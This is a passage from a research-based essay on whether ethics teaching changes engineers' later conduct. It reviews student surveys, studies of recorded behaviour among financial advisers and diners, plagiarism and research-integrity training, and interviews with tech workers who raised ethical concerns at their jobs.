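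Recruiters also have a strong presence on some campuses. According to The Stanford Daily's *Concerns over ethics, diversity lead some Stanford students to say no* (2021), large technology companies pay more than $12,000 for a table at a Stanford career fair. The newspaper also found students who resisted recruitment, including a doctoral student in communication who declined an interview with Google.

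In Abdalla's survey, 22 of the 27 final-year students and graduates from the universities of Toronto and Waterloo had applied to one of the five big companies, compared with 6 of the 15 from Queen's University, also in Ontario. The researchers note that these companies recruit actively at Toronto and Waterloo, and that the student culture there is more competitive. Some of the best evidence that ethics modules raise students' interest and confidence comes from Toronto, yet 15 of the 19 Toronto students in this group had applied. The groups are tiny and nobody knows how many would have applied without the modules, so these figures don't show that the modules failed. But any effect of a module on job choice would be hard to separate from the effects of recruiting and campus culture, which may be much larger.

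### Concern over the course of a degree

Students learn what counts as good engineering from their whole degree, and an ethics module is a very small part of it. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech found that engineering students at MIT, Olin College, Smith College and the University of Massachusetts Amherst grew less concerned about ethics during college, with declines on all four of her measures. For three of them, students rated how much professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, and how people use machines mattered to a successful career. The fourth, social consciousness, combined the personal importance of improving society, helping others in need, being active in the community and promoting racial understanding.

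In *Trained to Disengage?*, an earlier analysis of 245 students at the same colleges, Cech (2010) found that the decline was uneven. Between the first and third years, the average rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19 on a five-point scale. The rating for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94, and for understanding how people use machines from 4.28 to 3.55. The largest drop was in the item least obviously connected to ethics. A student who specializes in chemical engineering could decide that understanding how people use machines matters less to her career and still care as much about the public.

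*Disengaging or Disappearing* also raises the possibility that engineering loses its most socially motivated students. Such departures can't explain the declines in Cech's 2010 analysis, which included only students who stayed in engineering, but they could make a graduating class less socially motivated than the entering class.

Cech blames a "culture of disengagement." In an interview for the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), she said that engineering students learn to leave social and political questions out of technical work and to value technical skills far above social ones. She said they also learn to believe that people succeed or fail on merit. Engineers who think poor people are to blame for their own poverty have less reason to consider them in a design.

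Cech wants engineering homework and tests to include graded questions about public welfare, an approach that resembles an embedded module. Her slides on the 2014 study offer some support. Students' later ratings on the four measures were about 0.26 to 0.35 points higher for each extra point of emphasis they thought their program placed on ethical and social issues. But students who care about ethics may notice it more in their classes. A summary of the study, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, reports that students' views differed little between the four colleges, although some colleges emphasized these issues more than others.

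More recent evidence suggests that the decline is not inevitable. In *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024) asked students at four other American universities questions very similar to Cech's social consciousness items. These students started in 2015, and Cech's started in 2003. Cech's students scored 2.94 in their first year and 2.74 in their final year, while Howland's scored 2.97 and 2.95.

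The later students also became more likely to disagree that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. Their overall score for moral disengagement stayed about the same, but they became more inclined to displace responsibility, as some of Abdalla's job seekers did when they blamed managers or legislators. The disengagement questions were mostly about everyday life, such as whether people who misbehave under pressure deserve blame, so the answers may be weak evidence of how the students would act as engineers.

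The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results contrast. They covered different colleges and decades, and Howland and colleagues suggest that the 2016 election and national debates about race may have influenced some of their students' answers. Only 226 of the 757 students who started their study completed all three surveys, although those who dropped out had given similar answers at the start. Howland and colleagues think that ethics teaching helped maintain students' concern, but they had no comparison group without it. Both studies covered engineering students in general, and computing students may differ.

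Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern*, plan to repeat Cech's questions every year at five California State University campuses, whose students are less affluent and less often white than hers were. They will also ask how the presence of military contractors affects students' education and goals. At the Long Beach campus, representatives of three contractors hold 7 of the 36 seats on the engineering dean's advisory council, while San Francisco State has no current public partnership with any contractor. The surveys could show whether students' concern falls faster where contractors are more visible, but they would not prove that the contractors caused the difference, because the campuses differ in other ways too.

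## Ethics instruction tested against recorded conduct in other fields

No one keeps a register of what software engineers do wrong, so studies of their conduct depend mostly on what they choose to report. Other fields have better records. American investors can look up an adviser's history of misconduct, universities can scan essays for copied text, and campus restaurants keep receipts. Zachary Kowaleski, an accounting professor at Notre Dame, said that a key barrier to testing ethics training is that it has been hard to observe both the training and what people do afterwards (quoted in Roddel, 2019, *Can ethics be taught?*). Researchers have observed both in a few cases, and the people who had more instruction behaved better.

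### The investment adviser exam

In the United States, financial representatives who want to sell investment advice at a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers, must pass a set of exams. One of these, the Series 66, has a technical part on investments and markets and a part on rules and ethics, which includes how advisers may charge and their duty to put a client's interests before their own. Until 2010, rules and ethics made up 80% of the exam. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which designs it, then cut their share to 50% in response to calls for more technical training. NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) describes an exam of 100 questions, with technical topics such as financial ratios and net present value. At that length, the change replaced 30 questions on rules and ethics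 with technical ones.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared the later conduct of advisers who had taken the two versions of the exam, using data on nearly 1.2 million advisers and representatives between 2007 and 2017. Word&Way's *Study Finds Ethics Can Be Taught*, a reprinted article by one of the researchers, reports that about 8% of people in these jobs have misconduct on their records. The offenses range from failing to tell a customer about a risk to forging signatures and theft. In any given year, advisers who had passed the older exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the newer one. As a hypothetical example, if 8 in 1,000 advisers with the newer exam committed misconduct in a year, about 6 in 1,000 with the older exam would have done so.

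The study by Kowaleski and colleagues is much better evidence of cause and effect than Cech and Finelli's national survey of engineers, which relied on people's memories of both their training and their conduct. The date of an adviser's exam shows how much ethics it contained, and the misconduct records don't depend on anyone's memory. Advisers also couldn't choose to answer extra ethics questions because the subject interested them. Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers with the same employer in the same location and year, so those who took different exams would have had the same managers, sales targets and market conditions.

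The two groups may still differ in conduct for reasons other than the exam, because everyone who took the older one qualified earlier. Advisers who qualified in 2008 started giving advice during a financial crisis, which may have made them more careful. The industry also had more time to remove dishonest advisers from the earlier group, which would make those who remained look better. The researchers compared people with similar experience, which reduces these problems but probably doesn't remove them. A more technical exam might also attract or pass different people, although Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that this does not explain their result.

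The exam change also meant that candidates studied more finance as well as less ethics. Advisers who felt surer of their technical knowledge might have sold riskier products and received more complaints. And the records contain only discovered misconduct. None of these objections obviously explains a gap as large as a quarter, but together they leave its exact size in doubt.

The older exam was also associated with less fraud, theft and deception. Kowaleski and colleagues think it changed what advisers regarded as acceptable, beyond informing them of the rules, because nobody needs an exam to learn that forging a customer's signature is forbidden. But fear could produce the same pattern if studying the rules makes the penalties more vivid. Andrew Sutherland, another of the researchers, allowed for something similar in MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019). He said that training can increase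 the value of an adviser's reputation as well as the psychological burden of misconduct. Advisers' reputations are unusually exposed because anyone can look up their records in an online database called BrokerCheck.

Advisers typically had about five years' experience as financial representatives when they passed the exam, and the least experienced responded most to its ethics content. Those with recorded misconduct or several years in the industry responded little or not at all. The researchers call this "priming", meaning that early exposure prepares people to behave well later. This is encouraging for universities, which teach people before they form work habits. But the exam's content mattered less at firms where misconduct was common, and universities don't control which firms their graduates join.

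Advisers with the older exam were more likely to leave an employer hit by scandal. After the news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts, they were the most likely of the bank's advisers to leave. When such advisers left a firm, a scandal there was also more likely the following year, perhaps because employees see the warning signs before the public does. Teachers of computing ethics hope graduates will be prepared to leave, among other things, but leaving may do little for the firm. Kowaleski told Roddel that the departures suggest corporate culture reinforces itself, since those who stay had less ethics training.

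### Meat ethics and restaurant receipts

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) examined an ordinary philosophy class, where students lost nothing if they ignored the lesson, unlike the advisers, whose careers were at stake in their exam. Peter Singer, a philosopher well known for advocating vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected a class on the ethics of eating meat to reduce the amount of meat students bought. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. He had found earlier that philosophy professors condemn eating meat much more often than other professors do, but report eating it about as often.

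The study took place in 2017 in four introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students enrolled. In one week, some discussion groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, and the others read an article by Singer on giving to charity. Each group discussed its article for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a short video on the topic. The researchers later obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students.

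The researchers concentrated on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. In the groups that had discussed meat, the share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%. In the charity groups, it stayed at 52%. The researchers looked for students who had become vegetarian and found only one who had bought meat before the class and clearly stopped afterwards. Most of the change came from many students buying meat somewhat less often, and some of them may have replaced a meal with snacks.

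The effect did not fade during the period the receipts covered. In the first two weeks after the discussion, 47% of the larger purchases contained meat, slightly more than the 45% over the whole period. The researchers estimate that the effect lasted at least several weeks. Most discussions took place in November and the data ended in December, so the receipts don't show what these students ate the following year.

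Assignment to groups was only roughly random. In spring, the researchers opened places in matched discussion groups a few at a time, which should have divided students fairly evenly, but they could not do this in the fall. The teaching assistants knew the hypothesis and chose which topic to teach. All those who taught meat ethics were vegetarians, and some told their students so. A student who ate less meat afterwards may have been following the argument or copying a likeable teacher.

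The researchers had originally planned to measure food choices with $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. In both groups, 10% of the students who used a voucher bought a meal without meat, but students redeemed only 373 vouchers, too few to reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points.

Other experiments give some support to the result from the receipts. In Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), 730 students in three classes read and discussed Rachels's article, and half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. A summary of the paper by Faunalytics, an animal advocacy research group, reports that attitudes, pledges and dining purchases all moved in the expected direction. Since all the students read the article, the design tests the effect of the video better than the effect of the class as a whole.

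Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020) used a stricter design. According to The Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, they randomly assigned some undergraduate classes to a 50-minute lecture on how food affects the climate and the others to a lecture on an unrelated topic. They then analyzed 49,301 meal purchases. Students who heard the climate lecture were 4.6% less likely to buy a meal with meat, according to PCRM, a physicians' group that promotes plant-based diets. That lecture also covered the health benefits of eating less meat, so it appealed partly to self-interest.

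In three randomized experiments, a 20-minute documentary greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021, *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*). The classes may have worked better because students discussed the argument with other people, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

At Riverside, too, attitudes were only loosely connected to conduct. After the class, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. But the correlation between a student's agreement and the share of purchases with meat was only −0.13. Students' stated plans to choose other food were also only weakly correlated with that share (−0.22). Jayapal and colleagues found a similar gap at Colorado between machine learning students'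 attitudes and their essays. Attitude surveys can overstate a module's effect, but they could also understate it, because a session might change what some students do without changing their answers.

The charity groups' results are a reason not to generalize from the meat result. These groups had the same kind of reading and the same 50 minutes of discussion, but they were less inclined than the meat groups to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries. The researchers suggest that some students reacted against the challenge or realized how much they would have to give up.

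### A plagiarism tutorial

Dee and Jacob (2010), in *Rational Ignorance in Education*, had more control over who received the instruction. They matched 28 social science and humanities courses at a highly selective American college into pairs, mostly by instructor or department, and chose one course in each pair at random. In the chosen courses, students had to complete an online plagiarism tutorial before the course website would accept their papers. The tutorial had 18 screens of definitions, examples of correct and incorrect use of sources, and advice on note-taking, followed by a nine-question quiz that explained each answer. More than 97% of these students finished the tutorial. None of the 573 students knew they were part of an experiment.

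The researchers collected 1,259 papers and ran them through Turnitin, a service that looks for matching text. Several people then read the suspicious passages instead of relying on Turnitin's scores, because about half of the papers with the highest scores contained no plagiarism. Often the software had failed to recognize a proper quotation. The researchers found plagiarism in 3.3% of the papers from courses without the tutorial, almost all of it sentences or phrases copied without attribution.

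The tutorial reduced plagiarism by about two percentage points, or two-thirds. If each set of courses produced about 630 papers, roughly 20 were plagiarized without the tutorial and 7 with it. With so few cases, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the researchers estimated a 41% reduction in their preferred analysis of whole classes. The direction is clearer, since plagiarism was more common in the course without the tutorial in 11 of the 14 pairs, less common in one, and absent from both courses in two.

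Students with lower admission test scores plagiarized most and improved most. Among those scoring below 1,200 on the SAT, the tutorial cut the plagiarism rate by about ten percentage points. Dee and Jacob therefore expect larger effects at less selective colleges, where such scores are common. But they tested only one college, and students with those scores made up less than a tenth of the sample.

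About a month after the semester ended, the researchers surveyed the students to find out why the tutorial had worked, and about half replied. Nearly all the students who had taken the tutorial answered three questions about plagiarism correctly, compared with 87% of the others. But those who had taken it were not significantly more likely than the others to think that a professor would notice or report plagiarism. Dee and Jacob conclude that the tutorial worked mainly by teaching students what plagiarism is and how to avoid it, and only slightly, if at all, by frightening them.

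The tutorial could also have worked as a reminder. Instructors encouraged students to do it early in the semester, but those who put it off had to read about plagiarism just before handing in a paper. They were in much the same position as the programmers at Bonn who were told to store passwords securely. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of lasting knowledge from that of a well-timed prompt, and it followed the students' papers for only one semester.

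### Research-ethics training

Scientists resemble engineers more than diners or financial advisers do. Like engineers, they work in teams, under pressure to produce results, on problems where the right course isn't always obvious. Many American universities train young researchers in the responsible conduct of research, including how to handle data honestly. The literature on this training is much larger than the literature on teaching computing ethics, but most of it contains little about how researchers behave.

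Watts and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of ethics instruction in the sciences did not include behavior as a measure of success. Schwitzgebel and colleagues explain that almost all the underlying studies had measured moral reasoning, attitudes, knowledge of standards or scores on the Defining Issues Test, which Jagger used with computing students. A strong average result would therefore show that training improves scores on these measures, but not that it stops scientists from altering data to make it look cleaner. *What is working what is not and what we need to know* (2017), a meta-analysis of business ethics teaching, found focused professional workshops especially effective but reported considerable problems with many of the outcome measures.

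*Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* (Crean, Gordijn and Kearns, 2024) reviewed 86 publications. Thirteen argued that teaching research integrity improves what researchers do, eight argued that it cannot, and both sides cited evidence. Crean and colleagues suspect the publications disagree because courses vary so much, or because most studies rely on researchers' own reports of their behavior. Surveys were the usual way to assess a course, and only three publications mentioned observing people.

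Some discouraging results come from studies that didn't track conduct. Antes and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research*, concluded that this instruction may be less effective than intended and may even do harm. It might make students too eager to avoid ethical problems, too impressed by their own ethics, or overconfident that they can handle problems that arise. Surveys of computing modules count a rise in confidence as a success. If Antes and colleagues are right, some of that rise could be overconfidence caused by the instruction, which a survey can't separate from justified confidence.

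*Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* (2019) reports a trial in which the intervention also failed to have the intended effect and, if anything, seemed to encourage researchers to rationalize. The team suggested that reforming scientists' workplaces might achieve more than trying to reform individual scientists. NCPRE, a research-ethics center at the University of Illinois, states that the evidence does not support the hope that training reduces serious misconduct. Because serious misconduct is rare, a study would need a very large number of researchers to detect a reduction.

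Poor delivery may explain part of the weakness. *America COMPETES at 5 years*, an analysis of training plans at research-intensive American universities, found that 86% gave the training in a single "dose". It quotes a warning from the report of a 2008 National Academy of Engineering workshop that "ethics is not a vaccine". None of the universities required the scientists who led research projects to take part in their trainees' instruction. Those who run Harvard's computing program, by contrast, want the professor to attend the module.

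### What carries over to computing

The successful studies differ from one another, which helps to show which features of the instruction might matter for a computing module.

| Feature | Adviser exam | Plagiarism tutorial | Meat ethics class | Typical computing module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear rule to follow | Yes | Yes | No, but a clear recommendation | Rarely |
| A required test | Yes, to qualify | A short quiz | No | A small assignment |
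| Penalties for the conduct | A public record, possible loss of the license | Academic discipline | None | Usually none |
| A specific act the person controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Time between teaching and conduct | Up to several years | Weeks | Days to weeks | Often years |

The only feature common to the instruction in all three successes is that it concerned a specific act a person could do or not do alone, such as copying a sentence, misleading a client or buying a burger. The meat class worked without an exam, a penalty or a binding rule, so these can't all be necessary. It also had the smallest proportional effect of the three, which would fit the idea that exams, penalties and rules help, but with only three studies in unrelated settings, that pattern could easily be a coincidence.

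Much of computing ethics is not about specific acts. Northeastern's module teaches that no formula settles what is fair, which is worth knowing but doesn't give an engineer a task as definite as putting quotation marks around a borrowed sentence. The machine learning engineers in Boyd's study had this difficulty when they agreed that a set of face photos was skewed but disagreed about how to correct it.

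Other parts of computing ethics involve specific tasks, such as salting and hashing passwords, checking whether the people in a dataset agreed to its use, adding text descriptions to images for blind users, or reporting a model's error rate separately for each group. Modules on these tasks probably have a better chance of changing conduct than modules on fairness in general, especially where engineers do harm because they don't know the right technique. Dee and Jacob's students improved mainly because they learned something they hadn't known, and in the bias experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, the engineers who reduced bias were those who understood the technical guide.

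A department that taught only definite tasks would leave out some of the most important questions, such as whether anyone should build a system at all. It could also turn ethics into a list of technical fixes, which Padiyath and colleagues suspect some courses already do. None of the studies of recorded conduct tested instruction meant to help people decide cases without a clear answer, so they don't show that teaching judgment is useless.

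Universities can copy the advisers' exam more easily than their licensing system. Advisers had to study rules and ethics until they could pass, whereas the writing task in Toronto's modules was worth 1% of the course grade. A department could put several ethics questions in the final exam of every core course. But most software jobs in the United States require no license, so an engineer who builds something harmful usually has none to lose, and future employers have no equivalent of BrokerCheck. If the older adviser exam worked partly by making people value a clean public record, an ethics exam for engineers would lack that part of its effect.

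The adviser study also compared an exam that was 80% ethics with one that was 50% ethics, and everyone who qualified had studied a good deal of it. The result supports giving a subject more weight in a demanding test. One or two class sessions are a much smaller treatment, so the result can't be used to estimate their effect.

Engineers also have less control over the outcome. A student can choose the vegetarian sandwich without anyone's agreement, but an engineer who wants to delay a release until the team has tested it on darker skin needs other people to agree, and she may face consequences for objecting. The choices that require the most sacrifice, such as turning down a well-paid job, are more like giving up luxuries than skipping a burger, and the charity class made students no more willing to give up luxuries.

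## What happens when engineers raise concerns at work

Engineers may fail to act on ethical problems for reasons other than a lack of training. Researchers who interviewed and surveyed people inside companies found many who had clearly seen a problem but could not get it fixed, although the researchers often sought out such people.

### Concerns, actions and reasons for silence

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited through Twitter, programming websites and channels about software ethics, and let respondents decide what counted as an ethical concern. Respondents averaged 17 years of coding experience, so few of them can have taken an embedded ethics module at university.

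The engineers' most common concerns were military uses of their work (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). How much they could change depended largely on how much of the business they questioned. Companies often had their own reasons to fix a bug. A harmful feature was harder to stop because a manager or client had asked for it, and engineers who objected to the whole business saw little point in saying so. One at a payday lender said he might as well ask the founders to shut the company down.

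Some engineers proposed technical fixes or argued that the ethical choice also suited the company. Others refused to do the work. One engineer on a hospital software project said a rushed update would put patients at risk and told a manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered the update. Another, who had to build a tool for getting past spam filters, deliberately built it badly. Refusing work had unpredictable results. One engineer turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had taken the job and done it poorly.

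Engineers who found it hard to act often mentioned financial worries, such as having a family to support or getting a bad reference. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't quickly find another. Hostile or hierarchical workplaces also discouraged people, but some respondents found it harder to object to a boss they liked. An ethics module can prepare students for an awkward conversation with a friendly boss, but it doesn't reduce the financial and visa risks of speaking up.

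The survey targeted people who had noticed a problem, so these results can't show how many engineers never notice one. A module might help those engineers most. Some engineers probably do lack knowledge of ethics. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries and found that their familiarity with AI ethics varied.

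### One engineer, two outcomes

One of Widder's interviewees worked as a consultant on software that helped decide which properties were eligible for insurance. He was told to round down each property's GPS coordinates. Cutting a latitude to two decimal places, for example, can move a house by up to 1.1 kilometers, which could put it on the wrong side of a boundary.

| Step | What happened | What could have helped |
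|---|---|---|
| Noticing | He realized that the rounding would wrongly deny some people insurance | A module, for an engineer who had missed it |
| Finding a fix | He proposed a third answer, "maybe", so that someone would check properties near a boundary | A module with technical practice |
| Persuading the client | She cut him off and said she didn't care | Practice in persuasion, perhaps, or the authority to insist |
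| Facing his manager | The manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him | Protection from retaliation |
| Leaving | He quit | Savings, family support or another job |

He didn't need an ethics module to notice the problem, because he had lost belongings in a flood himself. Stakeholder analysis might have helped a colleague without that experience by prompting them to ask who lives near the boundary. By the third step, he had done everything a module teaches, but the people with the authority to accept his fix didn't want it. He later suffered anxiety and depression, and kept his distance in new jobs so it would be easier to leave if asked to do something unethical.

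The same engineer had also reported a problem in a simulation of construction cranes. This time everyone was already nervous after several well-publicized crane accidents, so the company launched a big investigation and traced the problem to a data entry error. He was presumably about equally good at noticing problems in both jobs, but only the crane company had a strong reason of its own to listen.

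A concern can go unaddressed for lack of time even when a manager agrees with it. Another interviewee's boss wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer suggested switching off the tracking whenever someone left the work site. His manager accepted that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work. The engineer resigned and later heard that the client had canceled the project.

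### Compliance and the fear of losing a job

A later survey suggests that many developers would go along with a request they had reason to question. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. More than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could surveil citizens, 74% said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the issue to someone more senior.

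These developers seemed aware that technology can do harm. About 78% agreed that people who create technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties, and roughly half of them saw unintended negative effects in their own company's products. But the sample was not random, and the question about surveillance was hypothetical. Some developers may also think such a feature is justified. One possible answer was to do the work "without significant objection", so some of the 74% would presumably have objected before giving in.

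Layoffs seem likely to have made engineers less willing to speak up, but no published study appears to have measured this. In IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, says developers are more afraid than before that they couldn't find another job, though this is one employer's impression. Widder's survey closed before the large technology layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023, and the engineer in the insurance case was still so confident about the job market that he thought developers had a special duty to be stubborn about ethics. If other engineers have since lost that confidence, the survey may make speaking up look easier than it now is.

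### Harm as someone else's job

Engineers may also do nothing because they believe that preventing the harm is another person's job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open source projects. Most AI systems combine components from many sources. A camera system that detects intruders at a power plant might start as academic research, become a free pretrained model, and reach the plant through a firm that adapts it to the existing equipment. Programmers design components so that others can use them without knowing how they work inside. This saves a lot of effort, but it lets each programmer ignore what happens elsewhere in the chain.

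Interviewees at every stage of development could assign responsibility to someone else. A researcher with a general method for optimizing models saw no risk of abuse specific to it, since people could abuse any machine learning. An engineer who built machine translation demos knew that translations could be biased, but expected the next engineer to know it too and thought the client had final responsibility. A technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for defense clients was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

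Some of this reasoning is sound, because someone who writes a general-purpose tool can't foresee every use and has less control over its use than the company that installs it. But even when each person's argument is reasonable, the result can be that no one deals with the harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which everyone can plausibly blame someone else.

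Northeastern's module already challenges the related idea that a technology is just a tool, and a module could also have students trace a component to the people it affects. But several of the engineers faced obstacles that a change of belief would not remove. One had no working time set aside for responsible AI. Another wanted to know where his software was being used. A third learned from a company announcement that executives had canceled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it.

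Engineers found it easier to recognize harm when they saw the people affected. One looked through a client's videos of garment workers, whose workday ran from six in the morning until nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realized that the system would report workers on a break as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person to inspect the videos. Courses can teach students to look at their data this closely, but the team's delay worked only because the client lost patience before the managers did.

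### Staff whose job is ethics

People who work on ethics full-time should suffer least from a lack of training. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. All but one had a graduate degree. They still had great difficulty getting companies to act on their advice.

Product teams mostly welcomed ethics staff, but those staff usually had no authority to delay a launch, and teams often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive. Managers also worked toward targets such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that it would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to reduce harm, and he never found strong enough evidence. Companies also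 reorganized their teams often, which could break up the relationships ethics staff relied on. James had three bosses in three months because of these reorganizations.

Siva, a director at a large technology company, told the interviewer that he had never needed the company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up there, although academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some engineers wouldn't know whom to ask for help.

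Because ethics staff lacked formal authority, they had to rely on persuasion and take personal risks. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees thought such pressures often fell hardest on people from marginalized groups, who were also among the most committed to the work.

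*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports similar problems from interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organizations in late 2019. Eleven practitioners did responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews, and some risked their promotion. Most of the organizations acted only under outside pressure, so practitioners would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out.

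Most participants in both studies wanted more attention to ethics, and they may have blamed their employers for rejecting advice that was impractical. But the obstacles they described are mostly matters of fact, such as who can stop a launch and what counts toward a promotion. Rakova and colleagues recommend giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a project. A few of the companies in Ali's study required an impact assessment at the start of a project and had a committee review sensitive uses, so a review didn't depend on an employee being brave enough to ask for one. The interviewees usually approved of these requirements.

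### Teaching people who lack power

These findings support the objection that ethics teaching makes individuals responsible for problems they have no power to solve. Widder and colleagues warn that training can fit the view that unimaginative engineers are the main problem, so that no one examines the business. Miklian and Hoelscher likewise worry that blaming developers lets executives avoid responsibility. Teaching could also harm the students who take it most seriously. The engineer in the insurance case, who left several jobs over ethical concerns, was once so upset about an assignment that he threw up in the parking lot before work. A module that taught engineers to notice more problems without giving them any way to act could cause more such distress and leave the software unchanged.

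The objection is right that noticing a problem is often not enough, but it can understate what individuals can do. The hospital engineer got management to reconsider an update. At several organizations in Rakova's study, managers created a full-time responsible AI team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models close to release. Rules also depend on people who can apply them, so a company with mandatory reviews but badly trained reviewers would still miss problems. Some of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed had filled in ethics assessments without knowing the answers or feeling entitled to give them.

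Defenders of ethics teaching can reply that courses can go beyond noticing and judging problems, and also teach students how to persuade a manager, where to report a problem, and how to act with colleagues. Widder and colleagues recommend this too. They cite a syllabus analysis by Fiesler, Garrett and Beard in which fewer than a quarter of the courses covered subjects such as capitalism, financial models or pricing, so many students may learn little about why a company would reject a reasonable fix. Some tactics for raising concerns work for some engineers, but no study has shown that students who learn them in class go on to use them at work.

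**Persuasion** has the most support. One machine learning researcher in Widder's study worried that a facial identification system, which works out who is in a picture, would lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team had too few people to build it, and the team switched to a system that checks whether two pictures show the same person. Kate, who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, told Ali's team that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Students could practice such arguments in class, but these people had learned them at work, and the arguments succeed only where the ethical choice also serves the company. The insurance client had no business reason to want a more accurate answer, or didn't think she had one.

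The evidence on teaching reporting routes comes mainly from the small elective that Cech and Finelli taught. The elective also covered the obstacles engineers face, and students read about companies that had withdrawn support for ethics research. The published survey results don't cover knowledge of how to intervene, so the evidence for that is students' comments, such as "Now I know what powers I have". One student had felt undervalued or dramatic when raising social issues in technical discussions, and now thought it was fine to do so. These comments are encouraging, but the students had not yet tested their confidence against a hostile manager. Knowing their options better could also lead some engineers to leave quietly, as Dave did once he saw how little protection he had.

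Less drastic options may be easier to teach. Rob Howard, a developer who runs an AI education company, told IT Brew that many organizations will reassign people who object to a project. One respondent to Widder's survey worked at a company where nobody had to take part in military projects. Reassignment protects the engineer's conscience and income, but the project usually continues without them.

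**Collective action** addresses engineers' lack of power most directly, because a company can replace one engineer more easily than a large part of its staff. Yet unions hardly came up in Widder's interviews, and the only interviewee who had tried to organize one did so alone. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), based on interviews with people organizing technology workers, found that many saw ethical responsibility as inseparable from their labor struggle. Most of the campaigns still put pay and job security first, and the organizers acknowledged the risk of retaliation. Graduates who had practiced raising a concern as a group might find it easier to look for allies, but they would still risk retaliation.

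## Why later behavior is hard to measure

A university could follow graduates into their jobs to find out whether modules change their conduct, but hardly anyone has tried. Teachers of research integrity have had similar trouble assessing their teaching for decades. Of the 63 publications in Crean and colleagues' review that discussed how to assess such teaching, 29 said the methods were missing or inadequate, and these complaints were spread evenly over the years the review covered. Thirteen publications said behavior was hard to assess. Their reasons included the cost of collecting the data and also the influence of other people, such as mentors, which more money would not remove.

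### Deciding which actions count

Researchers have to define good conduct before they can count it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose to study meat partly because most philosophers who write about factory-farmed meat agree that the typical North American should eat less of it. Students also choose meals every day, and receipts show what they chose. The researchers point out that a resolution to "be kinder" would be much harder to score.

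Many problems in engineering have no clear ethical answer against which to measure an engineer's behavior. An engineer who dislikes a surveillance project could refuse to work on it, stay and argue for limits, or resign. Thoughtful people disagree about which is best, and the answer may depend on things a researcher can't see, such as who would replace the engineer.

One way around this is to count any response. Padiyath and colleagues asked people whether they had acted on an ethical concern, yes or no, so talking to a colleague counted as much as refusing a project. They acknowledge that this oversimplifies. The measure also misses engineers who design a product well from the start and so have nothing to object to.

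Another way is to measure only conduct that nearly everyone approves of, such as storing passwords securely or checking a model's error rate for each group of users. The results are clear, but they don't show whether a module helps engineers with harder questions.

### Flattering answers and full marks

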